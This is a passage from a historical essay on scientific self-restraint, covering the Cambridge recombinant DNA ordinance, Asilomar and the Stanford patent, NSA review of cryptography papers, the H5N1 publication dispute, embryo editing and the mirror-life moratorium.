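The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint an Experimentation Review Board. A letter to the council records his reasoning (City of Cambridge, 1976). Sullivan rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He mentioned, too, the problem of scientists with "a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation".

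He instead chose residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked with a local hospital's board, a public health nurse and an infectious disease specialist. Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a critical history of the controversy, was also a member. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that former board members advised the board's successor committee.

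The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and demand answers from the universities through its chairman. Its members worked rather like a jury and met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper. In December they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions.

The council adopted their proposals on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had first tried to ban the research completely. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted for the new rules only after his ban failed, and that he filed an affidavit to make that clear. Another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, argued that a ban would not work because scientists who couldn't do the research in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

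The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It required weakened bacteria of at least the EK2 standard for all P3 work and banned anything more hazardous. Institutions had to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers, including in their intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee needed a technician and at least one outside member approved by the city. Any experiment for which the NIH later lowered the required containment needed approval from a new city committee, which could also inspect laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory.

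The citizens were thus fairly close to the experts on safety. They differed mainly on whom the rules should cover, who should monitor compliance and what should happen to violators. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*, the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, thought the board had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

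This is good evidence that people without training in molecular biology can learn enough to make a sensible decision about it. But it comes from one board in an unusually well-educated city, and the board started with the NIH's detailed guidelines. Sullivan also asked the board a narrow question, whether P3 research might harm public health, so its agenda, like Asilomar's, left out the ethics of genetic engineering and its commercial uses.

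But the arrangement lasted. McKibben (1980) reports in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that when companies wanted to manufacture products with recombinant DNA, the council revived the board to study the question. The city's later code applies to "all use" of the technology in Cambridge (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, 2022). Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate their universities' research, according to the National Library of Medicine.

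### Why Congress passed nothing

The Cambridge moratorium prevented some research at Harvard. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that members of a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued a discovery that Californian scientists made in the spring of 1977. The discovery was probably UCSF's cloning of the rat insulin gene. Harvard's biologists had good reason to resent a local rule that did not apply to their competitors.

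Many researchers therefore asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules, as Fields explains in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Kennedy's Senate bill would have provided them, but through an independent 11-member commission with six members from outside biology. The Senate report argued that HEW was the wrong regulator because NIH, which was part of HEW, financed so much of the research.

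Scientists' organisations fought this bill. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, helped assemble what he called "an amazing coalition" of more than two dozen groups. They objected to the cost of a new bureaucracy and to the fines, and argued that four years of research had shown the dangers were smaller than feared. Halvorson also complained that the bill's local committees would "delegate too much authority to lay people". One-third of each committee would have been non-biologists from outside the institution, though they could still have been scientists. A university lobbyist hoped the Senate would let the bill "fester awhile" over the summer.

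In 1973 the Gordon Conference had asked the Academy to act, but in June 1977 it sent Congress a letter with 137 signatures opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Berg came to oppose any federal, state or local law on the subject.

The main proposals differed more over who would enforce the rules than over how safe a laboratory had to be:

| Rules | Who had to obey | Who was in charge | Penalties |
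|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Scientists with NIH money | The NIH | Loss of funding |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Everyone experimenting in the city | The health commissioner and a city committee | $200 a day, possible closure |
| Kennedy's Senate bill, 1977 | All laboratories | A national commission, mostly non-biologists | Fines, loss of licence |
| Interim House bill, 1978 | All laboratories, for two years | The secretary of HEW | $5,000 fines, loss of HEW grants, court orders |

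Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member, described the last of these in a memo for congressional colleagues. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, he wrote that nobody had seriously proposed safety standards other than the NIH's. He blamed the failure of the 1977 bills on their administrative detail, which had attracted many amendments, and on scientists who did not understand administrative law. Zimmerman was promoting a replacement bill, so he had an interest in calling the earlier opposition a misunderstanding. Halvorson seems to have understood the Senate bill quite well and disliked what it would do.

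The House bill then ran into a dispute over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, as Harvard wanted. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The chairman of the House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Congressional staff found errors in it and wrote another, which one aide still called "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win*.

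Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter rules. Environmental groups agreed with him, and a White House official told Chira that Cambridge seemed to have worked out a liveable compromise that the administration would hate to override. By June 1978 the House bill had left committee and there were rumours that Kennedy might drop his own, but Congress passed neither bill.

Scientists' opposition therefore only partly explains the defeat of regulation. Their organisations did a great deal to stop Kennedy's commission, but Harvard lobbied for a federal law, provided it would overrule Cambridge. The new evidence about K-12 also made the danger seem less urgent.

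The NIH was meanwhile preparing to relax its guidelines. Pamela Lippe, an environmental lobbyist, suspected that it wanted weaker standards in place before Congress could write the existing ones into law. An NIH spokesman denied this, saying the revisions predated the bills then under discussion. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, complained that the NIH was not accountable to the public at all. That overstates the case, since HEW could overrule the NIH and Congress controlled its budget. But after the bills failed, no federal law made companies answer even to the NIH.

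### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Yi cites Krimsky, Charles Weiner, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Alyssa Botelho among the scholars who fault the Asilomar conference for treating risk as a technical matter and excluding wider ethical and social questions. In this view, by defining the problem as keeping bacteria inside laboratories, the biologists made themselves the natural people to solve it.

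The record supports much of this. Baltimore told the opening session to leave out the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of the technology. He thought the ethics and politics of human engineering would obscure the discussion of hazards. The organisers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz, but did not. When Donald Brown asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer had proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research.

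Science for the People sent the Asilomar conference an open letter. Its signers, who included molecular biologists, did not believe that their profession was "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They asked for the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The organisers handed out copies on the third morning, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

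A four-day meeting could hardly have settled eugenics and germ warfare as well as containment, and Baltimore's decision to exclude the first two made agreement much easier. But it left those subjects without a forum, because the conference named no other body to take them up and the NIH's guidelines, like the conference, dealt with safety.

Critics also argue that the biologists used restraint to keep control of their field. Some of the evidence comes from people who admired the conference. Fredrickson says the central theme of the controversy was scientists' belief in their right to regulate themselves. At the meeting, Lederberg said he worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Yi thinks asking the NIH to oversee the research gave scientists considerable power over its future.

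But the biologists' fear was probably sincere in 1974. A group that only wanted to keep control would have been foolish to hold a press conference about a danger nobody had demonstrated. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for private research, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' restraint as an admission of guilt: "Where there’s smoke, there’s fire." Berg had also given up his own experiment in 1971, when hardly anyone outside the field knew about it, and Boyer and Cohen then overtook his laboratory. The lobbying of 1977 is much better evidence of a wish to keep control, because by then the scientists were objecting specifically to lay members on committees.

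Some biologists did not trust their own profession's judgement either. In a submission printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), they wrote that "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" about their own work and interests.

### The case for leaving it to the experts

Berg thought the controversy had begun as a scientific question and should mainly have stayed one. Speed is a strong argument for his view. The biologists went from a public letter to interim national rules in about seven months, while Congress debated for longer and passed nothing. If the biologists had waited for a law, they would have either stopped their experiments indefinitely or gone ahead without rules.

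The Cambridge case weakens this argument a little, because the city's citizens and council went from the first hearing to a binding ordinance in less than eight months. But they started with the experts' guidelines and were governing only one city. The comparison suggests that the biologists were right to act quickly in 1974, but there was time to bring in other people before the NIH issued its full guidelines in 1976.

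Defenders also point to the biologists' technical competence. Molecular biologists knew more than senators about plasmids, but most of them knew little about epidemics, as Anderson had made Novick's group admit. The Cambridge board, which included an infectious disease specialist and a public health nurse, was not obviously less qualified on that subject.

Asilomar was not secret either. The organisers let the journalists there record the sessions to help them write their stories, though not for broadcast. The organisers also kept their own tapes, which historians have since used. This was unusually open for a scientific meeting and let the public examine the decision afterwards, but the embargo on reporting kept readers from objecting before the vote.

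The biologists' critics were asking who had the right to decide. The most common defence is the safety record, but it has little bearing on accountability, because a group can make a safe decision without answering to the people it affects.

### A patent application during the pause

The criticism about commerce has become stronger as historians have read more of the correspondence. Yi's study of Stanford's patent, published on 18 February 2025, shows that some of the people most involved in the pause knew about a commercial interest that most conference participants were unaware of.

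In May 1974 the New York Times reported that Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, one of Berg's graduate students, had put frog DNA into bacteria. The article suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read it and approached Cohen. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that private industry should not get all the money from university research. On 24 June Cohen filed an invention disclosure, a form describing to the university what he and Boyer had invented.

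A month later both men's names appeared on the letter asking biologists to defer some experiments. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the pause. It could not have waited for Asilomar, because American law gave inventors a year from publication to apply, and the first of the relevant papers had come out in November 1973.

Stanford's attorney then asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign away any claim to be inventors. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused. Morrow wrote to Berg on 23 January 1975, a month before the conference. He also asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for, and insisted that other scientists be able to do their research "without restraint by your patent".

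On 10 February Reimers described a discussion with Stanford's biochemists about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They considered abandoning the application or giving it to an outside organisation. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. According to the historian Matthew Cobb, whom Yi cites, Berg also feared that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety.

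So Berg did not raise it at Asilomar. Helling asked Cohen about the application there, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Some news of it spread, and a Rolling Stone reporter described a man hiding behind his hat like "a newly busted big-time mobster". Cohen later admitted he was the man. Most participants, however, seem not to have known about the application.

Yi's account contains no sign that the patent influenced the pause or the Asilomar rules. The pause restricted Cohen's own field, and he voted against the final statement. Stanford's lawyer also said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally from the patent. But the university stood to gain, and Boyer was already considering making hormones with the technique in 1974. Other scientists needed to know this to judge the advice they were getting. Berg's worry about a distraction was understandable but a poor reason to withhold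 this information.

Cohen later argued that the patent could make the research safer, because Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. This would have filled the gap that Congress left, although licensees would have answered to a university collecting their fees. Yi doubts that it worked, citing the breach at UCSF. The breach is weak evidence, since UCSF already had to follow the guidelines, and Stanford's patent application was still pending in 1977, according to Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*.

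In an anniversary assessment, Yi calls the pause's intention "laudable" but concludes that it failed to deal with the commercial motives emerging around it. Years later, a scientist who had been at Asilomar similarly regretted that the conference did almost nothing about "the impact of big-business-driven biotechnology on the universities and society in general". It is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this, because Morrow had raised the question with Berg in the patent correspondence a month before the conference opened.

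## Four later attempts compared: cryptography, bird flu, embryo editing and mirror life

In November 1976, while Cambridge's moratorium on recombinant DNA research was still in force, the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a paper that alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The paper set out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, governments had kept cryptography almost entirely to themselves, and in the United States the NSA was responsible for it.

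Cryptographers eventually agreed to let the NSA see their papers before publication. Influenza researchers, geneticists and synthetic biologists later tried other kinds of restraint. These attempts differed in what scientists held back, what they sacrificed by joining, who could break the agreement and who enforced it. Those differences help explain how long each attempt lasted.

### Sending papers to the NSA

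In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its coming conference might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA, according to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), written for a National Academies panel. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own.

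Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally present his work. But as Hellman remembered it, the lawyer added that the university couldn't go to jail for him if a court found him guilty. Two of Hellman's students talked to their families and decided to stand on stage while he presented their papers, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. The conference went ahead that October, and the government did nothing.

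The NSA had real reasons to worry about published research. Foreign governments might use it to adopt codes the agency couldn't break, or to find weaknesses in the codes they already used. It might also help them attack American codes, and the United States was still using some encoding equipment that dated from soon after the Second World War.

Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, first tried to get a law restricting publication, but Congress was not interested. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas.

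Inman then asked for talks. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes the group's members as eight academics, most of them mathematicians and computer scientists, and one NSA lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had not sought or received security clearances, so the NSA could not show them its evidence.

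In early 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial of voluntary prior review. An author would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, deletion or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, the author and the journal could publish as they chose.

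This resembled Breit's system of 1940, but physicists ran Breit's system and shared the aims of most authors. The NSA wanted to read other people's messages, while many cryptographers were trying to make that harder.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the only member of the group to dissent. In 1978 the government had ordered him to keep one of his inventions secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests. Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real code systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one. He also thought that businesses and private citizens needed good cryptography more than the NSA needed them to go without it. He suggested that the NSA should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way ...".

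### How many papers the NSA changed

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures, according to Wallerstein. It thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau's article, though published the following year, gives a lower count of 35 papers, with "minor changes" in two. On either figure, the NSA objected to only about one paper in twenty.

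Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, nevertheless concludes that the scheme had failed. He says its intended participants had "all but officially ignored" it, a phrase he takes from a book by the journalist James Bamford. But the field's few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers was about half a year's output. It seems more accurate to say that many people took part, though many others did not. Pierce was also arguing for a new law, which would seem more necessary if the voluntary scheme had collapsed.

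Authors whose papers raised no concerns lost almost no time by taking part, because the NSA reviewed papers at the same time as the journals. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Professional societies also asked very little of their members. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's request without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit their papers but didn't check whether they had.

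The NSA disliked the simultaneous review that made the scheme painless, because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through and do serious damage. This is a fair criticism of any system that depends on authors to send in their work. If one paper in a thousand is catastrophic, a scheme that catches half of all papers will have a good record almost every year but still have an even chance of missing the catastrophic one.

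The scheme was voluntary, but Inman had said that the NSA might seek legislation if the talks failed. The National Science Foundation also attached conditions when it funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in December 1980. He had to report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. A panel advising the foundation thought that the study group's separate voluntary system was "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research.

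### A decade of review

The scheme continued for years after its trial ended. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that authors had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988. The NSA would no longer give exact figures, but it said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had decided not to publish because of an NSA request.

The main story in Landau's later article is a failure of compulsory secrecy. In January 1987 the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered three Israeli computer scientists to keep secret a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. American colleagues telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government withdrew the order. The NSA would not comment, but Adi Shamir, one of the inventors, publicly thanked it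 for its help. Landau suggests that the agency wanted to stay on good terms with academics, because researchers who hand over their papers save it the trouble of finding out what they are working on. The voluntary system gave the NSA early notice of every paper it received, even when it asked for no changes.

A better test came in 1989, when Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood on the stage in 1977, was working at Xerox. He had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption, and Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, though the NSA had no record of reviewing the paper. One of Merkle's readers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites worldwide. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Gilmore faced no criminal charges and that Xerox did not plan to sue him. Merkle disagreed with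 what Gilmore had done.

The author and his employer had both withheld the paper, but it became public anyway. Gilmore had not written the paper or made any promise about it, and he wanted to protest the suppression of research. Computer networks let him break the secret in an afternoon or so.

An NSA spokeswoman said at the time that the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received. If that rate held for the 500 papers submitted by early 1988, the NSA had some objection to about 35 of them. That would be more than the early figures suggest, though "approves" may mean only that the agency asked for no changes.

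Inman recalled that the review process lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because uses for cryptography exploded. A worldwide industry will not send its papers to one office the way a few dozen colleagues can.

He also changed his mind about the danger. People outside government adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than he had feared. After foreign spies stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he worried more about weak security in American companies. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good cryptography available. Hellman and Davida had already made the same argument in the 1970s. An agency that judges a paper's danger by its own mission will tend to miss how withholding the paper harms others.

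The researchers had their own biases. Hellman later said that he had let his ego decide during the fight with the NSA, because he thought he would never again have so much influence. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, said that a researcher with a breakthrough wants people to know about it and is therefore "an interested party".

### Two papers on bird flu

The biologists' next large dispute combined both kinds of restraint, since the researchers were asked to withhold details of finished work and then agreed to pause further experiments. By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two groups funded by the NIH had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, and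 Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

On 12 October 2011, eight members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) began receiving the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the rest of the board's 22 voting members soon joined them, along with two dozen advisers and non-voting members. They deliberated for five and a half weeks.

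In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without some key details because it feared bioterrorism and the accidental release of the viruses. The board could not compel anyone. But the NIH agreed, and both journals held the papers, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

By then the experiments were finished, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. The board was therefore in much the same position as Szilard in March 1939, trying to protect the details of a result that everyone knew existed. Its task was somewhat easier, since it had only two groups to deal with and both depended on the same funder.

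The obvious compromise was to send the full details only to health officials and researchers who needed them, but officials never built a system for doing so. One obstacle, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, was that American and Dutch law restricted the export of sensitive information. Sending the details privately to a country where bird flu was spreading, which might have needed them most, could have been illegal. Openly published research is generally exempt from American export controls, so publishing the details was legally easier than sharing them with selected recipients.

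In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported publishing both papers in full. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts (NSABB, 2012). Fouchier had meanwhile explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. This time the board supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, according to KFF. The decision brought the board into line with the international panel (MDedge, *U.S. Biosecurity Board Synchs with WHO on H5N1 Flu Papers*).

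*Nature* published Kawaoka's full paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the board's original advice delayed the details by about half a year. The 12–6 vote is perhaps more informative than the reversal, because all eighteen experts had read the same manuscript and heard the same arguments, and a third of them still thought some of it was too dangerous to print. An ordinary journal editor or an author working alone can't expect to judge the danger much more reliably.

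### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still on hold, influenza researchers from around the world announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses spread more easily among mammals. In *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, the letter that ended the pause, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) said they had wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, describe the safety measures and let governments review their policies.

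These aims differ from those of 1974, when Berg's committee wanted to evaluate the hazards before anyone went further. The influenza researchers called their work important from the start and paused to explain it, which they could do without finding out whether the experiments were too dangerous. Their aims also included no clear test for when to resume, and the planned 60-day pause lasted a year.

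No one is known to have broken the pause. Forty scientists endorsed it, including the leaders of both groups, and the experiments needed high-containment laboratories. Fouchier and Kawaoka also had less to lose than most people who join a moratorium. They had already done the experiments that made them famous, and although they gave up a year of follow-up work, their main competitors had stopped too.

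On 23 January 2013 the signatories declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules, which did not include the United States or Japan. Fouchier said they had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long it would take to settle its rules. According to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), he planned to restart within weeks the part of his research that the NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had to wait for American guidelines.

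For a year, the scientists' promise to pause and a funder had both kept these laboratories from doing the experiments. When the promise lapsed, only the work that depended on American funding stayed on hold.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He complained that nobody had carried out an independent assessment of risks and benefits, and that scientists and funders with an interest in the work had dominated the meetings held during the pause. He also said that health officials had promised a broader discussion like Asilomar but had not held one. *Nature*, which had published one of the papers, agreed in an editorial that an independent assessment was still missing.

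Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board who also ran the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, wanted the research to continue but thought that officials had not tried hard enough to find a way to share details selectively. *Nature*'s editorial credited the year-long pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits and better explanations of safety precautions. NIH officials Collins and Fauci, whose agency had paid for the experiments, praised the researchers for allowing "time for thoughtful consideration".

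Governments also began to write rules. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* lists a policy on overseeing research that people could misuse, dated 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting. Canada required the highest level of laboratory containment for H5N1 transmission work. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process. The government's pause lasted more than three times as long as the scientists' pause, and the researchers it affected had not agreed to it.

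### Edited embryos

Berg and Baltimore, who had helped organise the 1974 pause, took part in a similar decision about human embryos in 2015. CRISPR, a tool that scientists adapted in 2012 to cut DNA at a chosen point, had made it much easier to alter genes. A child who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to descendants. After meeting in Napa, California, that January, Berg, Baltimore and other scientists publicly discouraged anyone from trying to create such a child.

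Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington that December. Its organisers declared that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed about the proposed use. They supported laboratory research on embryos, provided nobody used those embryos to start a pregnancy.

The statement avoided the word "moratorium", and its second condition, broad agreement in society, was hard to interpret. Scientists can test whether an edit has hit the wrong gene, but there is no accepted test for such agreement, and the organisers did not say who would decide that it existed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies made the position less clear by suggesting that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight.

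In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, though doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Almost everyone in the field condemned the experiment. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had warned the public. Like the biologists in 1974, they had no agreed place to report a violation.

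The embryo case shows that most scientists' compliance can matter little. Thousands could have observed the 2015 statement because they never wanted to edit an embryo for pregnancy. The statement needed to change the behaviour only of the few who did, and for them being first was an attraction, as it apparently was for He Jiankui, who seems to have expected admiration.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Chinese rules had already forbidden what he did, but the penalties were weak, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime. The scientists' norm did not stop him, but it helped persuade the government to punish him and write a stronger law.

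In March 2019, Berg and 17 others, including the geneticist Eric Lander and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. Each country would promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and found broad agreement at home. The proposal was more precise than the 2015 statement and relied on governments to control their own clinics. Some leading scientists, including Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign, and governments never adopted the plan as an international agreement.

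National laws covered part of the gap. A 2020 policy survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted it. Since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. In 2023 the organisers of a third international summit said that it "remains unacceptable at this time".

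In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would study how to edit embryos safely. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both described their immediate work as research, which the congressional restriction does not prohibit if it is privately funded. When a company is ready to attempt a pregnancy, it can also look for a country with looser rules. Genentech found the same gap for privately funded work in the NIH guidelines in the 1970s, but heritable editing has a much larger potential market now than recombinant insulin had then.

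In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Their members develop treatments that change a patient's own cells without affecting descendants. They had good scientific reasons to object and also a business reason, because another scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their therapies. This kind of self-interest makes restraint more durable because it gives one part of an industry a motive to watch another.

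### A cell nobody has built

With mirror life, scientists tried to stop before the dangerous result was possible. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms throughout.

Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A whole mirror bacterium could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to detect it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

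In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these concerns in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers not try to build one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work. They did not want to restrict mirror-image molecules in general.

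Some of the authors had been working towards the mirror life they now opposed. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had started research on making a mirror cell and gave it up after discussing the dangers with colleagues. Berg had done much the same in 1971. A warning is more convincing from people who are giving up their own project than from their rivals, though these authors were giving up a distant goal and had plenty of other work.

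The scientists who raised the question of mirror life took it to meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and another in Manchester in September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Its advice does not bind governments, but it moved the question beyond the original group.

Participants in these discussions disagreed about which steps toward a mirror bacterium to avoid, a harder question than whether to make one. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, could help chemists produce drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism would leave researchers a short and tempting step away from making it, while banning much earlier work would prevent useful chemistry to guard against something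 that may never happen.

Nobody was able to break the moratorium on mirror life when it began, so we can learn little from it so far about whether scientists will obey one. It does show that scientists can identify a danger and agree on a boundary before careers and companies depend on crossing it. These biologists may have decades to reach an agreement, while the physicists of 1939 had weeks.

### What the cases have in common

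| Attempt | What scientists held back | Who could defect | Cost of joining | Who enforced it | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Results on neutrons | Any nuclear physics laboratory | Possible loss of priority, with no end date | Nobody | Weeks | The French refused and Columbia published |
| Fission, 1940 | Papers on uranium | Authors who could publish elsewhere | Late publication under the original date | American journal editors | Months under scientists, then years under officials | The government took control |
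| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Any well-equipped laboratory | A delay of about seven months | Nobody formally, though most needed NIH money | Seven months | Asilomar replaced it with safety rules |
| Cryptography, 1981 | Parts of a few papers | Any author, journal or reader | Sending a copy and perhaps making changes | Nobody, though the NSA had threatened to seek a law | About a decade | The field grew too large |
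| Bird flu, 2011–2013 | Details of two papers, then further experiments | Other high-containment laboratories | Late publication and a year without follow-up work | Journals and the NIH | About half a year for the details, a year for the pause | Full publication, then a declaration by the researchers |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Any skilled team with access to a fertility clinic | Nothing for most, fame for a few | National laws of varying strength | Nearly three years before a known breach | One scientist defected, but most others still refrained |
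| Mirror life, 2024 | Attempts to build a mirror bacterium | Nobody yet | Giving up a distant goal | Nobody, though the authors asked funders to help | Since December 2024 | No end date |

Scientists restrained themselves most reliably when a few people controlled something they needed. In 1940 this was space in American journals, and in 1974 and 2012 it was largely NIH money. The people in control did not have to threaten anyone, because a physicist who knew that the *Physical Review* would consult Breit had little reason to rush a paper. He Jiankui did not depend in this way on anyone who knew what he was doing and was willing to stop him.

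Scientists also gave up little by joining in the cases that went well. The physicists of 1940 kept their original dates of submission, the biologists of 1974 lost seven months, and the cryptographers usually lost nothing. This is encouraging for anyone designing an agreement, because the sacrifice can often be made smaller. But it also makes the record look better than it is. If scientists mostly agree to small sacrifices, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do when a large company or a Nobel Prize was at stake.

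Narrow descriptions of what was forbidden also helped. Pierce recounts that the American government's voluntary press censorship in the First World War largely failed, partly because the information appeared in publications that had not joined. In the Second World War, the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing particular types of military information, and compliance was generally good. The 1974 letter also specified two types of experiment. By contrast, the 2015 summit statement left room for argument about when its conditions had been met.

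A fixed end date seems to matter less than one might expect. The bird flu pause lasted six times as long as planned with no known defections, and the physicists who withheld papers at Breit's request did not know when they would see them in print. They had reason to believe that their rivals were waiting too. Joliot had no such reason in 1939, and a promise about the length of the delay would not have given him one.

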